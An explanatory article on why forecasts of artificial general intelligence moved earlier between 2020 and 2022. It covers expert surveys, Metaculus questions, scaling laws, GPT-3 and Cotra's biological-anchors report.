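# How and why AGI timeline forecasts have shortened since 2020

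## What a timeline forecast says, and where forecasts stood at the start of 2020

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most interest centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Computer scientists have polled one another about AGI timelines since the early 1970s, and in the late 2010s the typical forecast was around the middle of the century or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the dates forecast by surveys, prediction markets and models have become much earlier since 2020. The change came in several jumps, with at least two reversals. Its size is hard to measure because the forecasts at the starting point were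 less certain than their medians suggest.

### What counts as arrival

Forecasters rarely agree on which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition depends on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as Holden Karnofsky explained in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving). The upheaval may also come after the forecast date, because Open Philanthropy meant the point at which AI developments make such an impact more or less inevitable.

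Two further milestones come from a survey that the research project AI Impacts helped to run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The survey question requires only that such machines could be built, so FAOL could arrive before employers bought them, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

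### A spread of probability

A full forecast gives the probability that the milestone will happen in each year. Adding these probabilities from the present through a given year gives the chance that it will have happened by the end of that year. The median is the year in which the total reaches 50%.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, finished a report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. She used the computation performed by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, summarises the result as an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Quoting only the median leaves out a one-in-ten chance of arrival by 2031 and a better than one-in-five chance of arrival after the end of the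 century.

A group's forecast also depends on how the individual answers are combined. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 170 experts, taken in 2012 and 2013, with a median of 2040 but a mean of 2081. Nobody can answer with a year in the past, but the form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean later. Later surveys combine whole probability curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities year by year. Other researchers have since taken the median of the curves' parameters, which is less sensitive to outliers. For the answers Grace and colleagues collected in 2016, averaging gives 2061 and the parameter method gives 2058.

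### Dates and years remaining

Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. If forecasts followed this pattern, the predicted arrival date would move ten years later every decade. The predicted date and the number of years remaining are therefore separate measures, and either can stay the same while the other changes.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not yet come, has a constant chance *p* of arriving in any given year. The chance of still waiting after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the median is the *n* at which this equals one half:

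*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 2%, *n* is about 34 years, so a forecaster at the start of 2020 has a median date of 2054. If five years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else relevant, the yearly chance is still 2% and the median wait is still 34 years. The median date is therefore 2059, one year later for each year that passed. A second forecaster who also started at 2054 and still gives that date in 2025 has become more bullish, because a 29-year median wait implies a yearly chance of about 2.4%.

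Real forecasts depart from this pattern to varying degrees. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, which treats past AI research as a run of failed trials, stays close to it in the near term. It put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8% if none had come by the end of 2020, and at about 4% if none had come by the end of 2028, which is roughly half a percentage point a year in both cases. Cotra's curve differs because it concentrates probability in particular decades. If 2030 came with no transformative AI and no other news, one would remove the 8% that the curve had assigned to the years before then and rescale the rest. The new median would be the year in which the original cumulative probability reached 54%. That year is only a few years after 2052, so a decade without transformative AI would move the median back by much less than a decade.

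For one forecaster and one fixed milestone, the passage of time alone can only push the median date later, so any move to an earlier date must have another cause.

### Whose forecasts

Most of the recorded forecasts come from five groups. AI researchers answer occasional surveys, which usually go to people who have published at the large machine learning conferences. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their AGI forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which is too late to show what they expected at the start of 2020. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast; it scores its users and pools their predictions. The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, funders and bloggers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, many of whom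 write on the forum LessWrong. The leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems before outsiders do, but they also have reason to impress investors.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2019

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML conferences, and 352 responded. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. It gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 122 years, by 2138.

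These two answers are inconsistent. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, and HLMI cannot come before FAOL. Yet the researchers put HLMI 77 years earlier. Even without curve-fitting, the medians were 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Different people answered the two questions, and those asked about FAOL were first asked when machines could replace specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. A subtler change of wording also mattered. Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% typically answered 40 years, while those asked for the chance at 40 years typically answered 30%.

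The respondents also disagreed widely. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, several experts were almost certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

Still, the 2061 figure matches a 2017 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which Toby Walsh asked a broader set of specialists a nearly identical question. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. These dates were later than those from earlier surveys, which had put the 50% date between 2035 and 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). Part of the difference probably comes from the definition, since Müller and Bostrom had required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human.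 Whatever the cause, successive surveys in the 2010s did not show AGI getting closer.

The next large survey went out in the autumn of 2019, with a small corrective round in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used forecasts from 289 authors at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences. They forecast when machines would collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a milestone called human-level machine intelligence. The combined median was 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method. The years remaining therefore fell only from 42 to 41, nearly matching a forecaster who sees the same chance every year and whose years remaining never change. Since the 2019 milestone was easier to reach than HLMI, the 2016 milestone, a like-for-like comparison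 might well have shown some lengthening.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents about HLMI again, using the original wording. They could match 49 individuals across the two surveys, and this group's median moved from 2062 to 2076. If people assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the passage of time alone would account for about three of those 14 years. The rest may reflect a change of mind toward later arrival, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant. The result still counts against the idea that experts were already shortening their timelines before GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020.

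Their nearer-term forecasts moved the other way, with the 2019 sample giving earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 narrow milestones that appeared in both surveys. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey required someone to achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible. Researchers had noticed that AI was progressing faster than expected in language and mathematics, but they did not apply this to their forecasts for general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' milestone forecasts and their dates for human-level machine intelligence.

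Events had not clearly shown that the researchers were too cautious, either. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to master the full set of Atari games around 2033, and the laboratory DeepMind achieved this in March 2020. But their forecasts taken together implied that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted only two.

### Outside the surveys

Records of other groups' forecasts are sparser. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and defines "weakly general" AI as, roughly, a single system that passes a set of tests at the level of a college graduate. The forecast in early 2020 was 2050, and it came from about 20 volunteers, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That is a small sample for the start of a trend line that journalists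 and analysts later quoted often. The better-known companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), uses a harder set of tests. It opened on 23 August 2020, so it has no forecasts from before GPT-3.

Evidence of the AI safety community's views comes mostly from individual forecasts. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Cotra's report comes closest to a considered community estimate, but Cotra wrote it from about May 2019 to July 2020, and GPT-3 came out during that time. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that the report gave transformative AI a roughly 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050, which was close to Cotra's overall view at the time. LessWrong users pooled their forecasts in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), and by 1 September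 the mixture, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. GPT-3 was out by then, and at least one participant mentioned forecasting after reading about it. Around 2050 is a fair guess for the community's median before GPT-3, but nobody seems to have measured it.

OpenAI's employees held an annual vote on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that half of them bet that it was likely within 15 years. Staff treated the vote largely as fun, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company founded to build it. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found even earlier expectations among the American public, with the median respondent giving a 54% chance of arrival by 2028. Respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave a similar chance, 50%.

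The table lists each group's starting forecast. The groups forecast different milestones, so the table is better used as a baseline for each group's later changes than as a ranking of the groups.

| Group | Source | Milestone | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Grace and colleagues | FAOL | 2138 | 122 |
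| AI researchers, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 41 |
| Researchers from 2016, asked again in 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | HLMI | 2076 | 57 |
| Metaculus users, early 2020 | The Decoder | Weakly general AI | 2050 | 30 |
| AI safety community, mid-2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 | 30 |
| OpenAI staff, around the start of 2020 | Hao | AGI | about 2035 | 15 |

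## GPT-3 and the first shortening, 2020

In 2020 a few forecasters brought their AGI dates forward by 15 years or more, while most AI researchers barely changed theirs. Two OpenAI publications prompted the forecasters' change. A paper in January showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor and whose performance continued the trend.

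### The scaling laws

A language model takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found that the loss follows a power law:

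*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

*N* is the number of parameters, *N*₀ is a constant, and the formula assumes plenty of text and training time. Loss falls in the same way with the amount of text (exponent 0.095) and with computation (exponent 0.050). Multiplying a resource by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%, and ten times the computation, spent efficiently, lowers it by about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much computation again, so steady progress requires budgets or hardware efficiency to grow exponentially.

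The trend relating loss to computation held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off, although they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. The depth and width of the network made little difference. A laboratory could therefore estimate the loss of a model far larger than any yet built before paying to train it. But nobody had a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss, and much of the debate about timelines in 2020 concerned how to fill that gap.

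Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that most extra computation should go into larger models rather than more text. This conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### What GPT-3 could do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before. They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia, using almost the same design as GPT-2, and trained seven smaller versions for comparison. The loss continued to follow the power law as computation increased by another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations.

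GPT-3 was surprising because people could use it for a new task without training it further. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular task, continuing its training on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its parameters. With GPT-3, a user could write between 10 and 100 worked examples into the prompt, add a new case, and let the model continue the pattern with its parameters fixed. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. Performance improved faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't.

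On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% when given examples. The previous record was 68.0%. It also got 80% of three-digit additions and all two-digit additions right. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. About 80 Americans also tried to tell real news articles from ones GPT-3 wrote, each around 200 words long. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

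The arithmetic results matter most for forecasting. Loss fell smoothly between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, but addition of small numbers went from unreliable to nearly perfect. Anyone extrapolating the loss curve would have predicted the loss correctly but not the improvement in arithmetic.

### The argument for scaling

The scaling hypothesis holds that existing methods can get most or all of the way to AGI with more computation and data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3 was strong evidence for it. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, the same day as the GPT-3 paper, though Branwen kept adding to it for months.

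GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 almost entirely because it was larger. Its design dated from 2018, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen had expected the returns from added size to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

The next premise is that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a model that starts by guessing at random and needs 8 bits to identify each character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and by the time the model reaches 1 or 2, its sentences sound human. People need about 0.7. The剩 remaining gap comes from rare mistakes, such as calling a character alive and then dead ten sentences later, or having ice cream melt in a freezer. A model can eliminate these mistakes only by keeping track of facts, causes and intentions. Each correction barely changes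 the average number of bits needed, so the last small improvements in prediction would bring the most intelligence.

Branwen argued that memorising the training text is the easy solution only for small models with little data. The internet contains too many sums to store, and a general procedure for addition takes up less room than a table of answers. Few-shot learning could have arisen in a similar way, because a general method for learning tasks takes up less room than a separate solution for each.

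The final premise is that a large company could easily afford to train much larger models. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, and the training took about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. Models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. If all these premises are right, AGI may need no unknown breakthrough, and its date depends mainly on when somebody buys enough computation. Forecasters can estimate that date from trends in prices and budgets, but they have little evidence for predicting when someone will have a new idea.

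The argument is weakest where it connects a model's loss to its abilities. Perfect prediction would require understanding, but that does not show that any affordable model will come close to perfect prediction. Branwen had long found the argument unpersuasive for this reason, since training might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. GPT-3 eased those worries by gaining new abilities at a modest cost, but Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted those abilities quantitatively, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

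Branwen mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, and predicted that a thousandfold increase in computation would cut the loss by almost another 30%. The first figure came from comparing a loss in bits with a loss in natural units. Measured in the same units, the loss fell by about 25%, so the thousandfold increase would improve prediction slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had. The correction strengthens Branwen's case, but it doesn't show which abilities would follow.

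### Objections at the time

Some of the doubts came from GPT-3's developers. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". One reason was the model's lack of grounding, since it was trained on text and not on video or physical interaction. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues expected researchers would need to add other methods, such as training on images, human feedback or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

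Critics whom Brown and colleagues cited had gone further and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. They pointed out that doubling the size of a recent model had raised its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%. GPT-3's 18-point gain on the same test undid that evidence but didn't resolve the worry about grounding. Branwen replied that a text model could be a large part of AGI without being all of it, because engineers could connect it to systems that see and act. His reply gives up the purest form of the scaling hypothesis but still supports shorter timelines, as long as the additions are easy.

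Another objection was that GPT-3 only matched patterns. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. The arithmetic test offers some evidence against simple recall. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits, and GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A reasonable reading in 2020 was that the model generalised on some tasks and not on others.

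Branwen also argued that calling a system "just" pattern matching proves nothing, since any successful explanation of intelligence would reduce it to simple parts. This is logically fair, but it does not show that GPT-3's parts were enough for intelligence. A later LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that bigger models would be useful and would produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning. It also predicted that they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, which later models disproved.

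The objection about cost follows from the power law, under which each further 11% reduction in loss multiplies the cost by ten. Branwen answered that machine learning budgets were tiny by the standards of big science, and that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost at most about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project. Ethan Perez, an AI researcher who posted in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, thought that a thousandfold increase in size was feasible but that communication between chips would become a serious problem beyond that. Another participant believed that a national project could achieve a ten-million-fold increase within 15 years. Those estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, so even people who accepted the rest of the argument could arrive at very different timelines.

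### Who moved, and by how much

Perez's forecast is an example of how people built the scaling hypothesis into their timelines. He gave a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing techniques would produce AGI, most likely between 2024 and 2037. He got this number by multiplying the chances of three steps: 3/4 for human-level language, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding the ability to act. He assigned the other 75% to the possibility that AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs, and spread it almost evenly over the century, with some left for later.

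Those figures put the overall median in the early 2050s. Without the scaling route, the same assumptions would give the late 2060s. If Perez had given scaling a 50% chance instead of 25%, the median would have fallen in the mid-2030s. Two people who agreed about GPT-3's abilities and how hard the breakthroughs were could therefore reach medians almost two decades apart because they gave scaling different chances.

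Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who joined OpenAI in 2022, has one of the best-documented changes of mind. In the LessWrong thread, he called his reasoning basically similar to Perez's, but he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within about five years if it needed no more than a 100,000-fold improvement in computation. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, where he now works, collects most of his earlier forecasts.

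| Date of forecast | What Kokotajlo forecast | Median year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 | about 2070 (inferred) | AI Futures Project |
| Early 2020 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 | about 2050 (inferred) | AI Futures Project |
| August 2020 | Full probability curve for AGI | late 2034 | *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* |
| November 2020 | About 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 | 2030 | AI Futures Project |

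The shift from 2070 to 2050 came before GPT-3, and both dates are rough inferences from a single probability. The November figure is for a point of no return, after which it would be too late to change how AI turns out, and this could come before AGI. A year later, Kokotajlo said in the LessWrong thread that his AGI median had moved "a bit" earlier, to 2030. The safest estimate is therefore that his forecast moved about 15 years earlier during 2020, from roughly 2050 to late 2034.

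Few others had moved as far. The pooled LessWrong forecast was still 2047 at the start of September. According to AI Futures Project, the 2020 forecast of Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo, was 2041 for weakly general AI, an easier milestone.

Metaculus users made the largest recorded shift of any group. Their forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 early in the year and fell to a low of 2032 by August, according to a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022). Another commenter also put it at 2032 in November. Participants in the discussion call the milestone "AGI", but the numbers match the weaker of the site's two questions.

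The fall of 18 years looks dramatic, but the wording of the question explains some of it. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
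- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

The conversation and pronoun tests are language tasks of the kind that GPT-3 had just made look easier, and Branwen expected a model of about 10 trillion parameters to pass the pronoun test. A forecaster could rationally move this date many years earlier while barely changing their forecast for AI that can do every job. Ryan Carey warned in a comment on Leong's post that a system could pass all four tests without being able to automate all human work. There were only about 20 forecasters at the start of the year, so a few newcomers could also have shifted the median without anyone changing their mind.

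### Cotra's report

While these forecasts were falling, Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong on 18 September 2020. The report, whose median was near 2050, uses brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Its comparisons include the computation of one human lifetime, the computation of all of evolution, and a network whose number of parameters is based on the brain or the genome. The estimates range from about 10^24 arithmetic operations at the low end of the lifetime comparison to 10^52 for evolution. Cotra spread 90% of the probability across these comparisons and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The report then projects cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets to estimate when somebody could afford each amount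 of computation.

Cotra's report was reassuring to readers who had just seen forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s. After more than 200 pages of analysis, Cotra gave only about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which would leave decades for safety research. GPT-3 could also seem reassuring in this framework. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of the lowest estimate for transformative AI, and it was nowhere near transforming the economy. That suggested to some that the true requirement was much higher.

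Others could look at the same comparison and worry that an ordinary company had almost reached the bottom of the range. The model also treats transformative AI largely as a matter of being able to afford the training, with no particular breakthrough required. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Forecasting transformative AI the biological anchors method in a nutshell* stressed the more worrying reading, pointing out that nearly every version of the calculation, including the conservative ones, gave a high probability of transformative AI this century. A median of 2050 was alarming compared with the common assumption that transformative AI was far off.

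Some of the report's strongest admirers thought its dates were too late. One reader, in a review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model, because people who disagreed could change an input instead of starting again. The same reader thought substantially less computation was needed than Cotra assumed. In 2022, Cotra agreed that the forecast was too late and moved the median to about 2040.

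Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. *Bio Anchors* summarises his complaint as an imagined exchange with Open Philanthropy. He says that people keep making biological estimates that put AGI 30 years away, and will still be doing so two years before it arrives. Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. If so, the predicted date does not move back as time passes, and the 30-year gap in 2020 is a coincidence. But that does not show that brains and evolution are good guides to how much computation is needed to train AI.

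### Why most people did not react

As a group, AI researchers hardly changed their forecasts. The next AI Impacts survey, in 2022, had a median forecast of 2059 in Epoch AI's reconstruction, compared with 2061 in 2016. No comparable survey took place in the months after GPT-3, so a brief reaction could have gone unrecorded.

One reason for the calm is that GPT-3 looked unimpressive by the measures researchers normally used. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) says that the GPT-3 paper appeared with no fanfare and that the model was commonly seen as a colossal waste for moderate gains. That view had some basis in the results. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, GPT-3 scored 87.7% with examples in its prompt, against 91.8% for the best fine-tuned model, which was far smaller. GPT-3 had still come close without any training on the task, but this mattered more to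 researchers interested in generality than to those interested in records. Researchers had also shown in 2019 that they could bring forward their dates for language milestones without changing their date for human-level AI.

The other large laboratories did not rush to copy GPT-3 either. By late October 2020, five months after the paper, nobody else had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3. Branwen blamed a lack of conviction, arguing that Google Brain wanted practical results and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with new algorithms for each part. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from scale, and that several expected the trend to continue.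 One participant compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment because it takes many specialists to run. Even a convinced laboratory would have needed time to assemble such a team, so five months is a short time in which to judge.

The public had less to react to, because most people could not use GPT-3 themselves. It drew some press attention once OpenAI let a limited number of people try it, and the stories, jokes and working code they produced with it impressed readers more than the benchmark tables had.

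## Later in 2021, earlier again in 2022

In 2021 Metaculus users reversed most of the previous year's shortening. Their forecast for weakly general AI, the easier of the site's two general AI questions, went from 2032 back to 2047. By April 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had fallen to 2036. That August, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mostly because she changed her mind about what such a system would need to do.

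### The Metaculus reversal

Most of the recorded dates come from forum users who compared notes under Leong's post of 12 April 2022. Two other sources allow a partial check. The Decoder puts the forecast in roughly the spring of 2022 at October 2042, which fits Leong's remark that the April forecast was six years earlier than the previous one. Metaculus also has a question about its own forecasts, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which resolved as June 2030. It opened before the harder AGI question existed, so it presumably refers to the easier one.

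| Date of forecast | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | Commenter on Leong's post |
| November 2020 | 2032 | Commenter on Leong's post |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Commenter on Leong's post |
| Around March 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 1 July 2022 | June 2030 | Metaculus |

The last figure is for "top forecasters", who may have expected AGI earlier than other users all along, so the drop after April may be smaller than it looks. The forecast for the harder question followed a similar path. A chart in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 forum discussion, shows the predicted date drifting later throughout 2021 and then moving sharply earlier.

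The passage of time explains very little of the lengthening. Between August 2020 and October 2021, the forecast date moved 15 years later, whereas a forecaster who assumed the same chance of AGI every year would have moved it by only 14 months.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Leong's post, asked whether the cause was that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. Nobody seems to have asked the forecasters, but a modest loss of confidence in scaling could have been enough. The example based on Perez's forecast showed that halving the chance given to scaling can move a median by almost two decades. However, a participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that 2021 was otherwise a good year for scaling, though forecasters may not have noticed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that COVID-19 distracted almost everyone, and that people were still judging AI by free translation and captioning tools that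 were far behind the best laboratory systems.

The 2020 low may also have been based on few forecasts. The question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020 and 284 by March 2022, and those who joined in between may have held more conventional views. The aggregate forecast was still 2032 in November, though, so the low reflected more than one stray forecast.

Newcomers are a better-documented explanation for the drop in spring 2022. Basil Halperin, another commenter, noted that the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month. Even if all 70 newcomers had given very early dates, an ordinary median would have moved only to the 38th percentile of the earlier forecasts. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and one forum user estimated that about √*n* new forecasts can substantially shift a question with *n* forecasters. That was about 17 for this question, so the newcomers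 could have caused the whole April drop. However, existing users were also revising their forecasts at the time, and the published totals do not separate the two groups.

### What the new models showed

Several striking results came out between March and July 2022. At the end of March, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model, and overturned Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra computation on larger models. It found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the best ratio. A laboratory could get a better model for the same money by making it smaller and training it on more text.

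Chinchilla also scored higher than forecasters had predicted on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group had started a contest in which paid forecasters predicted scores on four AI tests. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% by June 2022, and Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

Google announced PaLM in early April. It had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and could explain jokes and solve problems that took several steps of reasoning. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had treated it as equivalent to the missing GPT-4. PaLM was mainly evidence that scaling up still improved models, which would have surprised forecasters who had lost confidence in 2021.

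OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into realistic pictures, appeared in the same week. It used a method called diffusion, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that nobody in June 2020 expected diffusion to take over image generation. None of the four tests in the easier Metaculus question involves making pictures, so DALL-E 2 was relevant to the forecast date for that question only as a sign of general progress.

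The run of announcements alarmed some readers. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought the post to a wider audience by quoting it in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). Its author soon withdrew the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" but stood by the probability. One machine learning researcher replied that over about 15 years their AGI forecast had already fallen from 60–90 years away to 2–15, and that the latest papers only reinforced the shorter forecast.

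In May, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm. David Johnston, a forecaster on the Metaculus question, explained how it changed his forecast. He had forecast 2034 when the community was at 2042. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system for both the language tests and the video game, even after each had become possible separately. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his forecast to 2026, even though he had not concluded that any of the tests was easier.

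Johnston was commenting on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), which criticised Yudkowsky for mocking the Metaculus forecasters without publishing comparable forecasts. Yudkowsky had called their updates "excruciatingly predictable". Kokotajlo agreed that the forecasters should have updated sooner, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo's complaint is fair about Gato's technology. It is weaker against Johnston, because he was uncertain about what laboratories would choose to build, and Gato was direct evidence about that.

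Yudkowsky also wondered whether Metaculus users would do better at predicting their own future forecast. They had done almost exactly that on the question that resolved as June 2030. When it closed on 26 April 2022, their median answer was May 2035, and they gave a 25% chance to a date before May 2031. They had underestimated how far the forecast would move in the next two months.

Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, on 30 June. It scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score in August 2021 had been 6.9%. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, but they had overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. Minerva came out only a day before the reading that put the Metaculus forecast at June 2030,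 so it can hardly have contributed to the fall there, but it was among the results that Cotra considered that summer.

### Cotra's new forecast

Cotra's revised probabilities for transformative AI were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability by 2036 had changed most, up from about 15% in her 2020 forecast. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the news on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

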